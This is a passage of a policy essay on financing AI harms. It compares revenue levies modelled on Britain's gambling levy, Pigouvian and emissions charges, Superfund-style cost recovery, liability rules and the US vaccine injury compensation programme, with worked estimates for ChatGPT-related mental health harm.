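Stakes are so large because gamblers bet the same money repeatedly. This casino keeps 4% of each stake on average, so a player who arrives with £100 and plays until it is gone will stake about £2,500. A 1.1% charge on stakes would come to £27.50, more than a quarter of what the player lost. The charge would also take a larger share of the yield from games with better odds for players. It would take about a fifth of the yield on American roulette, where the house keeps 5.26%, but more than the whole yield on a game where the house kept 1%. Casinos would then have a reason to drop the games with the best odds.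 HMRC's *UK Betting and Gaming Statistics background and references* (2025) lists only one duty that still applies to stakes, the one on the National Lottery.

A levy on profit can fall to zero even when customers lose just as much. If the casino spent another £8 million on advertising and won no new customers, it would have no profit to levy, but a levy on yield would still raise £440,000. Profit is also easier to move abroad. The Treasury notes that remote betting companies based overseas pay no British corporation tax on remote gambling, whereas since December 2014 the duties on online gambling have depended on where the customer is.

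Yield is a sensible compromise for gambling because it excludes money that customers win back, operators cannot easily reduce it by spending more, and the regulator can check it. But many companies hold several licences, and industry respondents told DCMS that charging each licence could tax the same business twice.

### The same bases for an AI provider

Gambling yield is stakes minus the winnings paid back to customers. AI customers win nothing back, so an AI provider has no separate figures for stakes and yield. Its revenue is the closest match for yield, since both are the net amount customers pay before the company meets its costs. Revenue minus computing costs is a weaker match, because computing costs go to suppliers rather than back to customers.

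The amount a levy raises depends heavily on which revenue it covers. Anthropic's worldwide revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion. Charging all of it at 1.1%, the top rate of Britain's gambling levy, would have raised $187 million and increased the company's operating loss by a third. Under the British split, about $37 million would have gone to research, $56 million to prevention and $94 million to treatment. A levy limited to revenue from customers in Great Britain, as the gambling levy is, would have raised far less.

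| Base | What a 1.1% levy would have raised | How a provider could reduce the charge |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $187 million | Sell less or cut prices |
| Revenue after computing costs | $94 million, if computing took half of revenue | Spend more on computing |
| Operating profit | Nothing | Spend more on anything |
| Tokens | Depends on the charge per token | Give shorter answers or count tokens differently |
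| Computing power | Depends on the charge per operation | Use more efficient models or do fewer checks |

The 50% share for computing costs is an assumption. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI already pay no federal corporate income tax because they are losing money.

Charges on tokens or computing power discourage some safety measures. Tokens are the small units of text or other data that a model reads and produces. Suppose a provider makes its agent check each action before carrying it out, as in the earlier example of the break-in. The check uses extra tokens and computing power, so either charge would make it more expensive. A levy on revenue would not change with the number of checks. A levy on revenue after computing costs would fall slightly, because the provider could deduct the cost of the check.

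Tokens are also hard to define. In Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026), Douglas Holtz-Eakin, president of the think tank American Action Forum, asks how anyone could identify one token when digital data can be divided and rearranged in endless ways. If each token carried a fixed charge, a company could owe less by redesigning its system to split the same text into fewer, longer tokens. The rate would also need to be set carefully. While running for governor of California, Tom Steyer proposed charging "a fraction of a cent" for every unit of data that large AI companies process, but didn't specify the fraction. If a provider sold a million tokens for $10, a charge of a hundredth of a cent per token would add $100 to the price, while a millionth of a cent per token would add one cent.

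Revenue is easier to audit, but a levy on it would depend on how the provider sells its model. Suppose a deployer pays a provider $100 for access to a model and sells a shop a finished tool for $320. A 1.1% levy on the provider comes to $1.10. If the provider built the same tool and sold it directly to the shop for $320, the levy would be $3.52, although the risk to strangers would be the same. Charging the deployer as well would remove that difference but tax the first $100 twice. Gambling companies made a similar complaint about their licences. The government could let deployers deduct what they pay to providers, as businesses do under value-added tax, but it would then have to collect the levy from thousands of companies instead of a handful.

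### What the proposed AI levies would pay for

Mistral, a French AI developer, has proposed the levy closest in size to the British one. It would charge providers, including Mistral itself, between 1.0% and 1.5% of revenue, AFP reports. The levy would apply to every company that sells or operates AI models commercially in Europe, including American and Chinese ones, and the money would go to new creative work and Europe's cultural sectors. ITPro's *Mistral CEO calls for AI cultural levy* explains that companies would in return gain protection from liability for training models on material they found online. Individual creators would not receive payments for the use of their work.

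The price of that protection looks low. Even if the levy covered Anthropic's worldwide revenue, 1.5% would have come to $255 million in the third quarter, so matching the company's $1.5 billion copyright settlement would take almost six such quarters. The levy would provide steadier income than lawsuits and would not replace licensing agreements. But an author whose books were used to train a model would lose a possible claim and receive at most an indirect benefit from a cultural fund. The European Parliament has instead recommended fair payment to rights holders and rejected a flat-rate licence for training.

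In the United States, most of the proposals are about jobs. Senator Mark Kelly introduced a bill in September 2026 that would tax digital advertising revenue, AI use as measured by the data it generates, and AI companies' "excess profits". The taxes would pay for an AI Horizon Fund, which Roll Call's *Tech taxes would drive Kelly’s labor-focused ‘AI Horizon Fund’* (2026) says would begin with $30 billion of public money, to be repaid over time. The fund would support job programmes and small businesses, and would raise unemployment benefit to at least 75% of a worker's former wage for 26 weeks. The bill also mentions mitigating harms from AI, but its main programmes are for workers. As long as leading AI companies lose money, the tax on excess profits would collect little from them, so much of the early revenue would probably come from advertising.

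Under Representative Greg Casar's bill, the AI Tax and Work Protection Act, large AI companies would pay either 2% of the value of their tokens or 3% of their AI revenue, whichever is more, according to *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026). Those rates would apply while unemployment was 5% or lower, and would rise with unemployment. Casar said in an interview excerpted by TaxProf Blog that the bill uses both measures to stop companies from quickly redefining a token to avoid tax. At the 2% and 3% rates, the token tax would be larger only when the tokens' value was more than one and a half times the revenue, so in most cases the bill would probably work as a revenue tax, with the token tax as a backstop. *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026) says that the proceeds would create jobs in housing, infrastructure,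 child care and elder care.

Senator Brian Schatz has drafted a tax on AI companies' revenue to help governments hire people who lose their jobs, according to *AI Tax Coming?* (Kumaresan, 2026). Senator Ron Wyden wants to tax data centre operators' gross receipts and give priority to displaced workers. *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals* (Leddy) also describes a bill from Representative Andrea Salinas that would charge larger data centres one cent per kilowatt-hour of electricity. Salinas expects it to raise $1.76 billion a year for purposes such as public lands, affordable housing and cleaning up hazardous waste.

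The economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood consider token taxes for a different reason. Faivre and Cen place the economists' work among studies of how governments could raise money if income shifts from workers to the owners of capital. About three-quarters of federal tax revenue comes from taxes on labour, according to figures Ramzanali takes from Korinek and Lockwood. If AI replaced many workers, taxes on tokens, computing power or consumption could make up some of the loss. Whether a token caused harm would hardly matter for this purpose, because useful tokens could also replace paid work.

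Senator Bernie Sanders's bill, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026), would collect shares instead of cash. A company with more than $200 million a year in AI-related receipts would issue enough new shares for the government to own half of it. A company with 100 million shares would issue another 100 million, and an investor who had owned 10% would then own 5%. This can work for a company that makes no profit, because the company pays no cash. The fund could pay out about 5% of its average value each year, for direct payments to the public and for services such as health care, education and housing.

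Sanders justifies the tax by arguing that AI gets its value from humanity's collective work. Victims of AI would have no special claim on the fund. The bill could still affect safety more than a 1.1% levy would. A public commission would vote the government's shares and appoint directors, who could put public safety and workers' welfare ahead of profit. But that power would come from owning half the company, and the government could get some of it through ordinary regulation. The government's shares might also lose value if it regulated AI strictly.

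Economists who criticise these plans mostly doubt that they would raise enough money. Elena Patel and Tracy Gordon of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, warn that a special tax on AI would slow its adoption and might still do little about the national debt, Leddy reports. They would rather change how the government taxes capital in general. Sean Bray of the Tax Foundation, another think tank, told Bloomberg Government that an AI tax would hurt innovation. He would prefer countries to extend value-added tax to more digital services. These are good arguments against relying on AI levies to replace taxes on wages, but they are weaker against a levy of about 1% with a modest budget for research and treatment.

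### How far the gambling comparison holds

A gambling company's yield is the amount its customers have lost. It isn't a measure of harm, since many people lose a few pounds and consider it the price of an evening's entertainment. The NHS estimated in 2021 that 0.3% of adults had a gambling problem and another 2.8% were gambling at risky levels. But gambling does harm largely through the losses, which lead to debt and family breakdown, and a company that persuades an addicted customer to keep playing will usually record a higher yield.

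AI revenue is not linked to harm in this way. The shop in the earlier example gains more from its tool than it pays for it, and the provider earns no more when the tool wrecks a stranger's server. A 1.1% levy would charge two providers with the same revenue the same amount, even if one processes invoices and the other sells companionship to lonely teenagers.

A revenue levy can also miss harmful uses completely. Someone who talks to a free chatbot for hours every night may bring in no revenue, and a provider may earn nothing when others download its model and run it themselves. Casar's bill addresses part of this gap by taxing companies that use a freely downloadable model to cut their workforce costs. The rule makes sense for a tax meant to protect jobs, but it would not reach a criminal who used the same model for fraud.

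Britain partly corrects for differences in harm by setting different rates for different gambling products. Governments could try this with AI, for example by charging more for companion chatbots and autonomous agents than for translation software. However, the gambling rates rely on licences that already separate slots from bingo, and on national surveys that compare problem gambling across products. An AI provider may not know whether a deployer has turned its model into a tutor or a companion. Charges based on measured harm would be more precise than a simple revenue levy, but they need better data.

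The British levy is a better model for paying for services than for deterring harm. A government could decide how much it needs to study AI-related injuries, run crisis services and train doctors, then divide that sum by the industry's revenue to set the rate. At their third-quarter pace, Anthropic and OpenAI together would take in about $108 billion a year, so a $500 million programme would require a levy of less than 0.5% if all that revenue were taxable. Like the gambling levy, it would not need to track each company's harm closely. It could also pay for the surveys that would make different rates possible later. But a family like the Raines would still have to sue for compensation.

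## Charges set by expected harm and the example of pollution taxes

A revenue levy charges a company for its sales, regardless of the damage they do to other people. In 1920 the economist Arthur Pigou argued for taxing the damage instead. Faivre and Cen recount one of his examples, factory smoke. A factory's owner pays for coal and labour but not for dirtying the neighbours' air, so the factory makes too much smoke.

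Under Pigou's rule, the tax should equal the harm done by one more unit of pollution. Suppose a factory can emit up to five tonnes, and each tonne earns it less than the one before and harms the neighbours more.

| Tonne | Profit from emitting it | Harm to the neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| First | $100 | $10 |
| Second | $80 | $20 |
| Third | $60 | $30 |
| Fourth | $40 | $45 |
| Fifth | $20 | $70 |

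Without a tax, the factory emits all five tonnes. It earns $300 and does $175 of harm, a net gain of $125. If it stopped at three, it would earn $240 and do $60 of harm, a net gain of $180. A tax of $45 a tonne, equal to the harm from the fourth tonne, makes it stop at three tonnes. A tax set at the average harm over five tonnes, $35, would be too low, because the factory would still earn $5 after tax from the fourth tonne.

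In symbols, let *B*(*x*) be the profit from emitting *x* tonnes and *H*(*x*) the harm. The best amount, *x\**, is where another tonne adds as much harm as profit, or *B*′(*x\**) = *H*′(*x\**). A factory that pays a tax of *t* per tonne stops where *B*′(*x*) = *t*. The two coincide when

*t* = *H*′(*x\**).

At $45 a tonne, the factory pays $135 in tax for $60 of harm, so a Pigouvian tax is not the same as compensation.

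Faivre and Cen describe three ways a company could respond to a tax on the electricity it uses for AI. It could design its models to give shorter answers, switch to more efficient algorithms, or raise its prices. Raising prices can also reduce the harm, since customers will use the product less.

### Taxing use instead of danger

Governments can seldom measure harm directly, so they tax something that tends to accompany it. The earlier example of the shop's AI agent shows what can go wrong. The agent cost $300 a year to supply and caused $100 of expected harm, which the provider could cut to $20 by spending $20 on a check.

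Suppose the government taxes each subscription. The provider owes the same tax with or without the check, so it leaves the check out. The best the government can do is charge the full $100, which raises the price to $400. A shop that values the tool at $380 gives it up, even though the tool's full cost with the check, including harm, would have been only $340. A shop that values it at $500 keeps it, and the missing check wastes $60 a year. The tax reduces use but doesn't make any agent safer. If officials could see whether the check was there, they could charge $20 with it and $100 without it, and the provider would add it.

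In *Corrective Taxation versus Liability*, Shavell (2010) proves a general version of this result. If a tax depends only on how much of an activity a company does, the company takes no precautions that cost money. When companies differ in ways the state can't see, the best single rate is the average expected harm. If half of all AI tools each cause $5 of harm a year and the other half each cause $35, the tax should be $20 per tool. People will then use the safer tools too little and the more dangerous ones too much.

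### Sweden's charge on nitrogen oxides

Sweden avoided much of this problem by charging directly for emissions of nitrogen oxides. These gases form when fuel burns, and they acidify soil and damage people's health. The OECD's *The Swedish Tax on Nitrogen Oxide Emissions* explains that Sweden introduced the charge in 1992 for large power plants, factories and waste incinerators, and made them monitor their emissions continuously. The charge supplemented existing rules, including limits in each plant's permit.

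The rate was 40 kronor per kilogram at first and has been 50 since 2008, according to the Swedish Environmental Protection Agency's annual report, *Kväveoxidavgiften* (2025). Nearly all the money goes back to the plants that paid it, in proportion to the energy they produce. In 2024, 288 facilities emitted 11,453 tonnes and owed about 573 million kronor. After administrative costs of 11 million and some adjustments for earlier and later years, the agency had 561 million to return. The facilities produced 65.2 million megawatt-hours (MWh) of energy, so the refund was 8.61 kronor per MWh.

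The two plants below are invented, but the rates are those of 2024.

| | Cleaner plant | Dirtier plant |
|---|---|---|
| Energy produced | 100,000 MWh | 100,000 MWh |
| Nitrogen oxides per MWh | 0.10 kg | 0.30 kg |
| Charge | 500,000 kronor | 1,500,000 kronor |
| Refund | 861,000 kronor | 861,000 kronor |
| Result | Gains 361,000 kronor | Pays 639,000 kronor |

Either plant saves 50 kronor for each kilogram of emissions it avoids. But plants have little reason to produce less energy, because the refund grows with output. The tax on subscriptions had almost the opposite effect, cutting use without improving safety. The drawback of the refund is that the price of energy does not reflect the harm from the remaining emissions. In 2024, 113 production units received more than they paid, and 302 paid more than they received. Pulp and paper mills lost 42.6 million kronor as a group, while power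 and heating plants gained 34.7 million.

The scheme depends on good meters. According to the Swedish EPA's *Environmental charge for emissions of nitrogen oxides*, an accredited laboratory must check each plant's equipment at least once a year, and officials can correct a plant's charge up to six years later. A plant that breaks the metering rules can declare a calculated figure instead, but this is set higher than its real emissions are likely to be, so bad measurement costs the plant money. The agency found that 19 facilities had not met all the rules in 2024, mostly because of problems with their monthly instrument checks.

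Emissions per MWh have fallen by about 57% since 1992. Between 2000 and 2024, the plants' energy output grew by 27% while their total emissions fell by 10%. According to the Swedish EPA, emissions from burning fuel in industry have halved since 1990, but those from industrial processes, which the charge doesn't cover, have fallen by only about 18%. The agency suggests that the lack of an incentive explains the difference.

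This is encouraging but doesn't show how much the charge achieved. Plants also had permit limits, and they burned less coal, oil and peat over time. Process emissions come mostly from one type of boiler in pulp mills, which may be harder to clean. Emissions per MWh have also stopped falling, from 0.175 kg in 2014 to 0.176 kg in 2024. One possible reason is that the charge's rate has not changed since 2008, so inflation has eroded it. The government now plans to extend the charge to the pulp mills' boilers.

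### Superfunds for waste, climate and AI

The original American Superfund taxes were much less closely tied to the harm. In 1980 Congress taxed crude oil and certain chemicals to help clean up toxic waste sites. The taxes lapsed at the end of 1995. Congress later restored the chemical tax from 2022 and the oil tax from 2023, when the oil rate was 16.4 cents a barrel. A refinery pays the oil tax whether or not it handles its waste carefully. The incentive to be careful comes from another part of the law, which makes companies liable for cleaning up sites they polluted. The taxes are most useful where the polluter has disappeared or can't pay.

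Vermont and New York borrowed the Superfund name in 2024 for laws that charge fossil fuel companies for past emissions. Vermont's law requires each company responsible for more than about a billion metric tons of greenhouse gases to pay a proportional share of the state's costs from climate change, such as those of the July 2023 floods (Frazier 2024, *Building an AI Superfund*). New York aims to collect $75 billion over 25 years. Business groups sued Vermont in December 2024, and the federal government sued both states in May 2025, arguing that federal law prevents a state from charging for emissions around the world. Frazier had also expected companies to object that Vermont's law punishes conduct that was legal at the time.

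Frazier proposes that states use the same approach to recover public costs from AI developers and from large companies that adopt AI. If cyberattacks increased and a meaningful fraction could be traced to advances in AI, developers would pay part of the public cost of recovery. Employers that replaced many workers would help pay for retraining. Frazier thinks dividing the bill might be easier than it seems because a few companies dominate the market, but concedes that assigning costs fairly is "a big if".

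A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage whoever emits it, but AI has no equivalent unit. Suppose provider A has 60% of AI users and its models contribute to $10 million of damage from cyberattacks, while provider B has 40% of users and its models contribute to $90 million. If the state divides the $100 million bill in proportion to users, B pays $40 million. A $20 million safeguard that halved the damage from B's models would save the public $45 million, but it would cut B's bill by only $18 million, so B would not add it. Dividing the bill by the attacks traced to each provider's models would fix this, but a state that could trace the attacks could often sue the provider instead.

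### When a tax works better than liability

Under strict liability, a company pays for harm that has already happened, so nobody has to estimate the risk in advance. If an AI agent wrecks a server, for example, the court needs to know what the server was worth. Its weakness is that many victims never sue, because they can't tell who harmed them or lawyers would cost more than they lost.

Let *p* be the chance that a victim of the shop's agent recovers damages. The check costs the provider $20 and reduces its expected liability by *p* × ($100 − $20), so the provider adds it only if *p* is at least 25%. If half of victims recover, the check saves $40 and the provider adds it, but if one in five recovers, it saves $16 and the provider leaves it out. In that case, a tax of $100 per subscription is better than liability, because neither makes the agent safer but the tax makes the price reflect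 the harm.

Shavell finds that the best combination is full liability plus a tax on the harm that lawsuits don't cover. If half of victims recover damages, the provider would add the check, leaving $20 of expected harm, and expect to pay $10 in damages. The tax should cover the other half, (1 − 0.5) × $20, or $10. The price would then be $340, the full cost of the tool. A government that taxed the whole $20 on top of liability would charge for $10 of the harm twice.

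Shavell suspects taxes may work better than liability for pollution of the air or large bodies of water, where each unit does similar harm and victims can rarely prove whose pollution hurt them. Liability is probably better for most accidents, such as those with cranes or oil tankers, because the danger depends on details that a tax collector can't see. Shavell's longer *Corrective Taxation versus Liability* (2011) adds that liability can be cheaper to run, since it requires work only when harm occurs. A tax works better for companies that couldn't pay damages, because they can more easily pay $20 a year than $1 million after an accident.

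### Which AI harms suit a tax

The case for a tax is strongest for data centres' use of electricity and water. Utilities already meter both, and a household whose bill has risen by $27 is unlikely to sue. The charge still has to match the cause of the cost. Faivre and Cen point out that using a gallon of water does more harm in a dry region than in a wet one, and that residents can end up paying for electricity capacity that data centres reserve but don't use. Ohio's regulator requires large data centres to pay for at least 85% of their contracted capacity for up to 12 years. A data centre that reserved 100 megawatts and used 60 would pay for 85 megawatts.

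Break-ins by AI agents are more like crane accidents. The danger depends on what an agent can reach and how well the provider tested it, and an outsider can hardly judge that from the provider's sales. The losses can be large, and investigators may be able to use server logs to trace where the intruder came from. Liability should therefore come first, with a tax only for break-ins that nobody can trace. Liability or contract also suits false output that costs a deployer or a professional money, because the victim usually knows which product was involved.

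The case for a charge is less clear for copyright. One author's loss may be too small for a lawsuit, but authors can sue together, as the $1.5 billion Anthropic settlement showed. Faivre and Cen suggest that a tax on AI training could include credits for companies that pay creators. A credit based on the total amount paid would encourage companies to sign a few large licences, while one based on the number of creators paid would encourage many tiny payments.

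Neither lawsuits nor a tax on measured harm suits misinformation. The harm is spread across millions of people who spend time checking facts or make slightly worse decisions. Few of them would sue, and regulators have no way to count the falsehoods that a model spreads. A general levy could at least pay for research or fact-checking.

Discrimination and loss of privacy may go undetected too, so lawsuits will miss many cases. This favours a tax on Shavell's reasoning, but Faivre and Cen object on principle that a price on violating someone's rights implies that some violations are acceptable. A company might treat the tax as a fee and carry on. Bans with inspections and fines seem better here, because they don't let companies pay to discriminate.

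Deaths after conversations with chatbots are the hardest case. The loss is large enough for a family to sue, but relatives may never find the conversations, and those who do must still show that the chatbot contributed to the death. Public investigators can sometimes find out more than a family can. In June 2026, several states subpoenaed OpenAI as part of an investigation into users' safety, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm* (2026). If many cases still never reach court, Shavell's analysis supports adding a tax, provided someone can estimate the harm.

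### Calculating a rate for ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.15% of people who used ChatGPT in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. About 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, with some people in more than one group. *OpenAI data reveals 0.15% of ChatGPT users express suicidal thoughts* (Çelebi, 2025) put ChatGPT's weekly users at more than 800 million at the time, so about 1.2 million people a week showed possible signs of suicidal planning or intent. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) put weekly users at more than a billion by September 2026. If the same share still showed these signs, that would be more than 1.5 million people a week.

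These figures count people in distress, whether or not ChatGPT harmed them. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes the death of Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old who had hidden her suicidal thoughts from her parents, her therapist and her best friend. Her conversations with ChatGPT show that she was in danger, but they cannot by themselves show whether she would have lived if she had not used it, or whether a better reply would have saved her.

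Setting a tax therefore requires several more numbers. If one in 500 of the 1.5 million people died by suicide within a year, there would be 3,000 deaths, and at $10 million per death the total loss would be $30 billion. The death rate and the value per death are assumptions, and so is the share of the deaths that ChatGPT caused. The last column below compares the result with $40 billion, OpenAI's yearly revenue at its third-quarter pace.

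| Share of deaths caused by ChatGPT | Deaths caused | Yearly charge per weekly user | Charge as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3 | $0.03 | 0.075% |
| 1% | 30 | $0.30 | 0.75% |
| 10% | 300 | $3 | 7.5% |
| 50% | 1,500 | $15 | 37.5% |

The charge could be trivial or large enough to change the business, depending on a share that nobody has measured. The other inputs are also uncertain. The 1.5 million people could be the same every week or different each week, so the yearly total could be anywhere from 1.5 million to 78 million. A larger group would include many people at lower risk, so deaths would not rise in proportion. OpenAI also accepts some false alarms to find more of the real cases. If its system wrongly flagged one user in 2,000 and OpenAI did not correct for this, false alarms would make up a third of the 0.15%.

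The attributable share could even be negative. If ChatGPT contributed to 30 deaths a year but led 40 other people to get help in time, a charge based on its net effect would become a subsidy, even though each of the 30 deaths would still be worth preventing. Pigou's rule may also not cover users' own deaths, since it concerns harm to people outside the sale. The calculation counts these deaths because a teenager or someone in a crisis can hardly have weighed the risk when opening an account.

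A flat charge per user would repeat the mistake of taxing subscriptions. OpenAI estimated that its 2025 improvements cut the rate of unsatisfactory replies about self-harm and suicide by 65%. If ChatGPT had been causing 1% of the deaths and those deaths also fell by 65%, the yearly harm would drop from $300 million to $105 million. A flat charge of 30 cents per user would not fall with the harm, so OpenAI would save none of that $195 million.

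Better research could narrow the range. A provider could release a new safeguard to randomly chosen groups of users first, and researchers could compare rates of hospital treatment for self-harm between users with and without it, with suitable privacy protection. Faivre and Cen suggest using tax revenue for a database of mental health incidents related to chatbots. The database would help investigators find patterns, but without a comparison group it could not show what ChatGPT caused. A levy of 0.1% on OpenAI's revenue would raise $40 million a year, while Congress provided at most $10 million for the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation in the 2026 fiscal year. Starting with a small levy that pays for measurement makes more sense than guessing a Pigouvian rate.

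### Proxies for AI harm

Until someone can measure harm directly, a government would have to base the charge on a proxy. Tokens are a poor one, because a model may use thousands to translate a harmless manual and only fifty to give a suicidal user dangerous advice. Faivre and Cen add that a tax on customers' tokens would miss the training of new models, and that companies could move work to systems outside the tax. Shortening answers to reduce the charge could also remove warnings.

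Computing power is a reasonable proxy for the electricity and water that a model needs, but not for the harm caused by its output. A tax on computing power would make an agent's safety checks more expensive and could also hinder useful training. Faivre and Cen warn that a tax on training might discourage deployers from adapting a model to their own purposes. Providers also use additional training to improve safety, as OpenAI did to change how ChatGPT responds to people in distress. If the tax applied only to computing time that companies buy from others, the largest providers could avoid it by building their own data centres.

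Incident counts are closer to the harm, but they depend on how hard a company looks. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny team that could not keep up with the disturbing material among millions of ChatGPT messages. Suppose each provider paid $10,000 for every badly handled crisis it found and reported. A provider that reported 1,000 cases would owe $10 million, while one with a more dangerous product that found only 100 would owe $1 million. The cheapest way for a provider to reduce its charge would be to shrink the team that looks for these cases.

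A regulator could draw its own random sample of messages instead. OpenAI estimated that 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, so a sample of a million would include about 500. Clinicians could judge the replies, but the experts who rated ChatGPT's answers for OpenAI agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time. These reviewers would also be reading some of the most private things people write. For providers that refused to take part, the regulator could copy Sweden and assume a high failure rate.

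Safety tests avoid the privacy problem, and Faivre and Cen discuss lower taxes for companies whose models do well on such tests. OpenAI's figures from October 2025 show how this discount could go wrong. The table compares the improvement on OpenAI's automated tests with the company's estimate of the improvement in real conversations.

| Subject | Failures on the test, before and after | Fall in failures on the test | Fall in real conversations |
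|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar emergencies | 73% to 8% | 89% | 65% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 23% to 9% | 61% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 50% to 3% | 94% | 80% |

The test was a fairly good guide to real improvement for self-harm. For psychosis and mania, a tax based on it would have fallen by 89% when the real improvement was 65%. OpenAI did not design the tests for setting taxes. It chose unusually hard conversations and says the error rates do not represent ordinary use.

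Results also depend on who writes the test. OpenAI developed MentalHealthBench with more than 80 licensed mental health experts and made it public, which lets outsiders check it but also lets any company train its model to pass. Outside testers can reach much harsher conclusions. Bonifacic (2026), in *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*, reports that the group, Common Sense Media, found failures in five key areas. Safety can also depend on more than the model's replies. Chakarian (2026), in *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents*, covers a report that the system for warning teenagers' parents had failed, which a test of the model's answers alone would miss.

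If a government used test scores, it should have outsiders write the questions, keep them secret and replace them often. It could also compare the scores with a sample of real conversations and base the tax on whichever showed more failures, so that a provider would gain nothing by doing well only on the test.

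## Compensation funds and the example of vaccine injuries

Even a perfectly set tax on harm can leave victims unpaid, because the money goes to the government. The United States has run a no-fault compensation fund for vaccine injuries since 1988. According to KFF's *Federal Vaccine Injury Compensation Programs* (2026), sensational television programmes about injured children had helped set off a wave of lawsuits against doctors and vaccine makers. Some manufacturers left the market and others raised their prices. Fearing shortages, Congress passed a law in 1986 that created the fund, called the Vaccine Injury Compensation Program.

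### From petition to payment

Suppose a one-year-old has a severe seizure ten days after a vaccination against measles, mumps and rubella (MMR). Her parents have three years to file a petition with the US Court of Federal Claims against the Secretary of Health and Human Services, not the manufacturer. Medical reviewers at the health department's Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA) read the child's records, and Justice Department lawyers represent the government. A special master, a court officer who works much like a judge, then decides the case.

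What the parents must prove depends on the Vaccine Injury Table, which lists injuries and the periods in which their first symptoms must appear. If an injury matches the table, the special master presumes that the vaccine caused it unless the government proves another cause. Peter Grossi, who teaches law at the University of Pennsylvania, explains the entry for brain injuries in *Stress-Testing Proposals to Add Autism to the VICP* (The Regulatory Review, 2026). A severe enough seizure counts if it happens five to 15 days after an MMR vaccination and no stroke or other recognised cause explains it. The girl's seizure on day ten would therefore qualify.

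In the second case, the parents could still win by proving that the vaccine more likely than not caused the injury. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Vaccine Injury Compensation Program and the Office of Special Masters* (2026), they would need a medical theory of how the vaccine could cause such an injury, a logical sequence of cause and effect showing that it did so here, and timing that fits.

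The programme pays for medical care and lost earnings with no overall limit, but caps payments for pain and suffering at $250,000. If a vaccine kills someone, the estate receives $250,000. A child who needs lifelong care may therefore receive millions of dollars, far more than the parents of a child who dies. The programme also pays the family's lawyers, even when the claim fails, if the family brought it in good faith and with a reasonable basis. Lawyers may not take a share of the award.

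Vaccine manufacturers fund the compensation through a tax of $0.75 for each disease that a dose prevents (Rizek, 2025, *Overview and Updates of the National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program (VICP)*). The tax is $0.75 on a dose of flu vaccine and $2.25 on a dose of MMR vaccine, which prevents three diseases.

In return, manufacturers received protection from lawsuits. An injured person generally cannot sue a manufacturer or a doctor for more than $1,000 without going through the programme first. A family that accepts the special master's decision gives up the right to sue. If the family rejects it, they can go to court, but the law generally bars claims for unavoidable side effects. Families may also withdraw and sue after 240 days without a decision.

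### What the programme has paid

By 1 August 2026 the programme had received 30,096 petitions and decided 26,670 of them, paying 13,310 and dismissing 13,360, according to HRSA's *Data & Statistics* (2026). KFF calculates that 77% of the petitions decided between 2016 and 2025 led to payment, up from 28% in the ten years before. In the earlier decade, special masters dismissed thousands of claims that vaccines had caused autism, after a long proceeding found no credible evidence for the link. In 2017 the government added shoulder injuries from badly placed injections to the table, and these are common and fairly cheap to compensate.

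Most payments do not establish that a vaccine caused an injury. Of the 11,050 people compensated on petitions filed between 2006 and 2024, 59% settled with the government, 36% had claims that the government conceded, and 5% won a contested ruling. Manufacturers distributed 5.65 billion doses in those years, so the programme paid about two people per million doses.

Decisions take two to three years on average. More than 3,400 petitions were pending in September 2025, or about 425 for each of the eight special masters the law allows. Legal costs are also high for a no-fault system. In the 2025 fiscal year, the programme paid $143 million to injured people and $64 million in legal fees and costs, so legal expenses made up about 31% of these payments.

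The trust fund held $4.7 billion in November 2025. In the 2025 fiscal year, the tax raised $131 million while the programme spent $314 million. Interest of $169 million and some refunds made up the difference. The tax can stay low because the fund built up a reserve over decades when revenue exceeded costs. A new fund for AI would have no such reserve, so it would need higher charges or a loan in its early years.

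### The fight over the table

In March 2026 the Informed Consent Action Network, an anti-vaccine group, petitioned Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. to add more than 300 injuries to the table. According to Insurance Journal's *RFK Allies Petition to Add More Than 300 Injuries* (2026), the petition relied on government-commissioned reports on possible side effects, which did not establish that vaccines caused most of the injuries. The group argued that the law requires only an "association", and that commissioning a study of a possible link was enough to show one. Dorit Reiss, an expert on vaccine law, said this stretched the legal definitions. George Washington University's *Public Health Law and Policy Experts Urge Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr* (2026) reports that a group of legal scholars urged Kennedy in May to reject the petition.

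The vaccine injury table has always been somewhat generous. Reiss told KFF Health News that it is a legal document that can include injuries for policy reasons even where the evidence is weak, but that the science clearly shows vaccines don't cause autism. Grossi estimates that adding only profound autism to the table would require more than $30 billion in awards a year. At the number of doses taxed in 2025, covering that would take a tax of about $172 for each disease a vaccine prevents, or more than $500 for an MMR vaccine. Claims for past diagnoses could add $100 billion to $250 billion, so the fund would run out if even 2% to 5% of the children already diagnosed qualified.

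Before the Secretary can change the table, an advisory commission has at least 90 days to review the proposal and the public has 180 days to comment. Opponents can also sue. But in January the health department dismissed half of the commission's members. Political pressure can also narrow the table. In January 2021 the department issued a rule removing shoulder injuries, then rescinded it after the administration changed. A table for AI injuries would face similar pressure. Providers would probably lobby to shorten it, and lawyers to lengthen it.

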